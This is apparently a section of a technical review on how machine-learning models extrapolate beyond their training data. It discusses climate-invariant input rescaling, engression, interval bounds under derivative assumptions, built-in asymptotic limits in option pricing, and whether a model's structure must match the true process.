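### Inputs that stay in range as the climate warms

Air at 14 °C can hold about 10 grams of water vapour per kilogram, and air at 22 °C about 16 grams. A network trained on data from the cooler climate may never have received an input of 13 grams. But 13 grams at 22 °C is a relative humidity of about 80 per cent, the same as 8 grams at 14 °C. Relative humidity therefore keeps a similar range when the climate warms.

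Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, used this idea for networks that estimate the effects of small-scale processes such as clouds in a climate model. They changed three inputs:

- Relative humidity replaced the absolute amount of water vapour.
- The buoyancy of an idealised plume of air rising from near the surface replaced temperature.
- For the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface, they used a version adjusted for how far the air near the surface is from saturation.

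The assumption is that the link between these new inputs and the outputs stays nearly the same in every climate.

The team trained networks on a simulated ocean planet 4 K colder than the present climate and tested them on one 4 K warmer. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted heating and moistening rates, in W²/m⁴.

| Model | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs, trained on cold | 288 | 759 |
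| Network, ordinary inputs, trained on cold | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, new inputs, trained on cold | 169 | 422 |
| Network, ordinary inputs, trained on warm | 386 | 362 |

The new inputs reduced the error in the warm climate by 81 per cent, bringing it close to that of a network trained on that climate. Most of the gain in the tropics came from relative humidity. The team chose the inputs partly by testing them on a climate 4 K warmer than the training one, but did not use the warmest climate to choose them.

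The new inputs were less successful when the geography changed. When tested on a planet with continents, the network trained on the cold ocean planet had an error of 297 with the new inputs, compared with 1,098 with ordinary inputs and 242 for linear regression. Two standard methods against overfitting reduced the error with the new inputs to 224. Evaporation scales differently over land than over the sea, which may explain part of the difficulty.

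All these tests used stored inputs, so they could not show whether errors would build up in a running climate model.

### Noise that reveals the curve beyond the data

Noise in the data can contain information about the curve g outside the training range, depending on whether the noise is added to the output or the input. Most regression methods assume it is added to the output, so that y = g(x) + noise. *Engression* instead assumes it is added to the input, so that y = g(x + noise).

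Suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs go up to 10, and noise between −2 and 2 is added to the input before g is applied. At x = 10, the outputs range from 8² = 64 to 12² = 144. The largest outputs show what the curve does near 12, although no recorded input is above 10. If the noise were added to the output instead, the outputs at x = 10 would range only from 98 to 102.

A method that learns just the average output at each x throws this information away. Engression therefore trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of outputs. The network receives x and a random number, and training minimises

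average |y − s| − ½ · average |s − s′|,

where s and s′ are two outputs generated for the same x with different random numbers. The first term keeps the generated outputs close to the data, and the second stops them from all being the same.

With unlimited data, the method recovers g up to the largest training input plus the largest noise value, which is 12 in the example. This requires g to be strictly increasing or decreasing near the edge of the data, and the noise to be symmetric and enter as assumed. The median forecast is then correct up to 12. A high percentile depends on g at inputs further out, so it is correct over a shorter distance. If all noise values between −2 and 2 are equally likely, the 90th percentile is correct only up to 10.4.

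In the heating example, suppose the true temperature in town differs from the weather station's reading by up to 3 °C. Days with a reading of 15 °C would then give some information about demand at 18 °C, but none about air conditioning, which starts at 22 °C. The flat stretch above 15 °C also breaks the condition that the curve always rises or always falls.

If the noise is actually added after the curve is applied, engression can converge to the wrong function. The paper gives an example in which the true curve is y = x + x² and the only training input values are 2 and 4. As data accumulate, engression tends towards the straight line 7x − 8, which gives 62 at x = 10, where the true value is 110. The paper calls a linear fit a useful fallback, since ordinary quadratic regression has no unique solution with only two input values.

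In a test on air-quality measurements, the networks learned to predict one pollutant from another using only the lowest quarter of the input readings. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond that range before it began to diverge. Networks of the same design that learned only the average gave widely different predictions from one training run to the next.

### An interval in place of one guess

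A weaker assumption can still limit the possible answers. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that a chosen derivative of the true function is never more extreme outside the data than inside. If the slope inside the data runs from s_min to s_max, then for any training input x₀ below x,

f(x₀) + s_min·(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + s_max·(x − x₀).

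Each x₀ gives an interval, and the method keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

For x² with training data from 0 to 3, the slope runs from 0 to 6. If the slope is assumed to stay in that range, the tightest limits at x = 6 come from x₀ = 3 and are 9 and 27. The true value, 36, is outside them because the parabola keeps getting steeper. The same assumption about the second derivative, which is 2 everywhere, makes both limits 36. The user therefore has to decide which derivative will stay within its training range.

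If a user needs a single prediction, the midpoint between the limits minimizes the worst-case squared error over all functions that the assumption allows. The method can also start from any model that fits well within the range of the data, including a random forest, and use that model's estimated slopes to calculate limits outside the range.

Pfister and Bühlmann propose measuring how much a prediction depends on extrapolation by dividing the width of the interval by the standard deviation of the noise. A ratio above 1 means the uncertainty from extrapolating is larger than the noise. The ratio can distinguish a harmless distant input from a risky one, because changing an input variable that has no effect on the output does not widen the interval.

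However, the measure is reliable only if the assumption holds. The winter demand curve has a slope of −4 at every temperature, so at 30 °C both limits are −20 and the interval has no width. The measure is therefore zero, as if no extrapolation were involved, although the true demand is 80. The records support this assumption no better than the looser one that gave an interval from −20 to 100.

### Choosing what happens at infinity

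Designers sometimes know how a function behaves at extreme inputs but not in between. They can then write the model's output as the known limiting function plus a learned correction, and multiply the correction by a factor that shrinks to zero far from the data.

Option pricing suits this method. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $100. If the share price is far below $100, the option is worth almost nothing. If the share price is far above $100, the option is worth about the share price minus $100, ignoring interest and dividends. These limits follow from the contract, so a trader knows them without data on extreme prices.

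Suppose the training data cover share prices from $50 to $150. At a share price of $300, the option is worth about $200. A tree ensemble would predict not much more than $50. A ReLU network that predicted $50 at a share price of $150 and continued with a slope of 0.95 instead of 1 would predict $192.50. A network with the right limit built in would predict about $200, although the limit does not determine how quickly the option's price approaches it. The limit would also be wrong if the seller might be unable to pay after such a large rise.

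### Whether a model must match the true process

The methods so far depend on people knowing something about the answer. *Exactness at Inference* argues that this is unavoidable for ordinary networks. According to the paper, a model generalises to an input outside its training data only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process, so the two agree on every permitted input. The formula x² meets this condition for a parabola. A ReLU network, whose output is made of straight pieces, does not meet it for a parabola, however small its training error, but it can for |x|.

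A model can meet the condition in one direction and fail it in another. The paper tests this with the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. One group of networks received only r, so rotating the input could not change their predictions. Their error was 0.046 at new angles, about the same as on familiar inputs, but 4.88 at new distances, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. The built-in symmetry was correct, but it gave no information about how the function changes with distance.

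The paper concludes that enlarging a network improves the fitted part but does not change the built-in part. As evidence, it cites Delétang and colleagues, who trained 20,910 models and found that the type of architecture predicted generalisation and that in some cases no amount of data or training time helped. Each model learned a single task from scratch, so the study does not show what very varied training data can achieve.

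Dakhmouche and Gorji also attribute the problem to the structure of networks, which they compare with physical laws. The Navier–Stokes equations describe both smooth and turbulent flow, but a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly. They also cite evidence that simple linear or seasonal models make better long-range forecasts than networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. They argue that this is because a network repeats one kind of function, while physical laws can generate many kinds of behaviour. The comparison is somewhat biased towards physical laws, since scientists have already tested the well-known ones in many conditions.

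The first remedy was to combine sigmoid networks of different depths. Outside the training range, this reduced the mean squared error on a sine wave from 1.17 to 0.08 but raised it on a tanh curve from 0.002 to 0.008. On electricity data, the error fell by 23 per cent over the shortest forecast window and by only 1 per cent over the longest. The combined network still cannot follow a sine wave indefinitely, because a sum of networks that level off also levels off.

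The two papers disagree about how much structure is enough. Dakhmouche and Gorji call for more varied building blocks, while *Exactness at Inference* requires a match with the true process. The need for a match is hard to dispute if "generalise" means being exactly right at any distance, because a model that always agrees with the process computes the same function. But most users need only a small error over a limited distance. The climate networks with new inputs were not exact but still removed most of the error in a climate 8 K warmer. *Exactness at Inference* acknowledges that a saturating network can stay close to a function that levels off. It presents its rule as an argument rather than a theorem, and accepts that the rule would be in doubt if a network improved steadily with scale on a function it cannot represent.

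### What larger and more varied data can do

Scale can also help by bringing new conditions inside the training range, so the model no longer has to extrapolate. In the climate tests, training directly on the warm climate reduced the error there from 2,167 to 362, slightly better than the 422 reached by training only on cold data with new inputs. Rasp and colleagues' network also worked across the range between two climates after training on both. Global weather data may have a similar effect, since heat that is new in one place is ordinary in another. Consistent with this, AI ensembles have matched or beaten a leading physics-based ensemble on local heat records.

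More data of the same kind does much less. Giving TabPFN v2.5 sixteen times as many rows hardly improved its exact answers on the highest rows of mathematical tables, because the extra examples also had low answers. More varied data can also fall short. The Swiss flood model's highest prediction stayed well below the largest Swiss flood on record, even with US rivers added to its training data.

Varied data and built-in structure can also work together. When Beucler and colleagues trained networks on both the cold and the warm climate, the networks with the new inputs still had lower error in about 95 per cent of comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that pre-training on large unlabelled datasets may teach a network similar transformations, by finding features in which unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones. If so, a person would not have to design each transformation.

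A large model might also write down the right form instead of approximating it. *Exactness at Inference* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on visual puzzles, in which models with the same architecture either wrote a Python program to produce the answer or predicted the answer directly. The programs did better on precise calculations and on puzzles that combined several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier visual patterns. The paper's rule allows a network to search for the program, because only the program runs at prediction time. Its case against scale is therefore weaker for systems that can find and run a formula than for networks that predict directly.

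But the training data still have to favour the right formula. No amount of winter data would let a model predict the town's summer demand unless the model had learned about air conditioning elsewhere. For a much warmer climate, varied data can come only from simulations, which may all contain the same mistakes.

### When the built-in law stops holding

Building a correct law into a model makes its extrapolation reliable only while the law applies. After the town insulates its houses, even a model with the full demand curve built in will overestimate demand on cold days, because the curve has changed.

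Rescaled inputs can even make such a change harder to notice. They are meant to make a warmer climate look like the old one, so a range check on relative humidity and buoyancy might pass nearly every column of air. If the warming came with more carbon dioxide, the checked values would stay within the training range while the predictions for radiation went wrong. Beucler and colleagues tested only changes in surface temperature.

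*Exactness at Inference* argues that a wrong formula is at least easier to diagnose than a wrong network, because people can read it and it fails in the same way everywhere. Without the sine function, the paper's formula search returned a wrong formula for a repeating pattern. The mean squared error on the noise-free training data was 0.02 instead of practically zero, which showed that something was missing.

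That warning appears only if the wrong formula fits the training data badly. The formula 100 − 4T is easy to read and fits every winter day exactly, but it forecasts −20 units at 30 °C, just as the ReLU network does.
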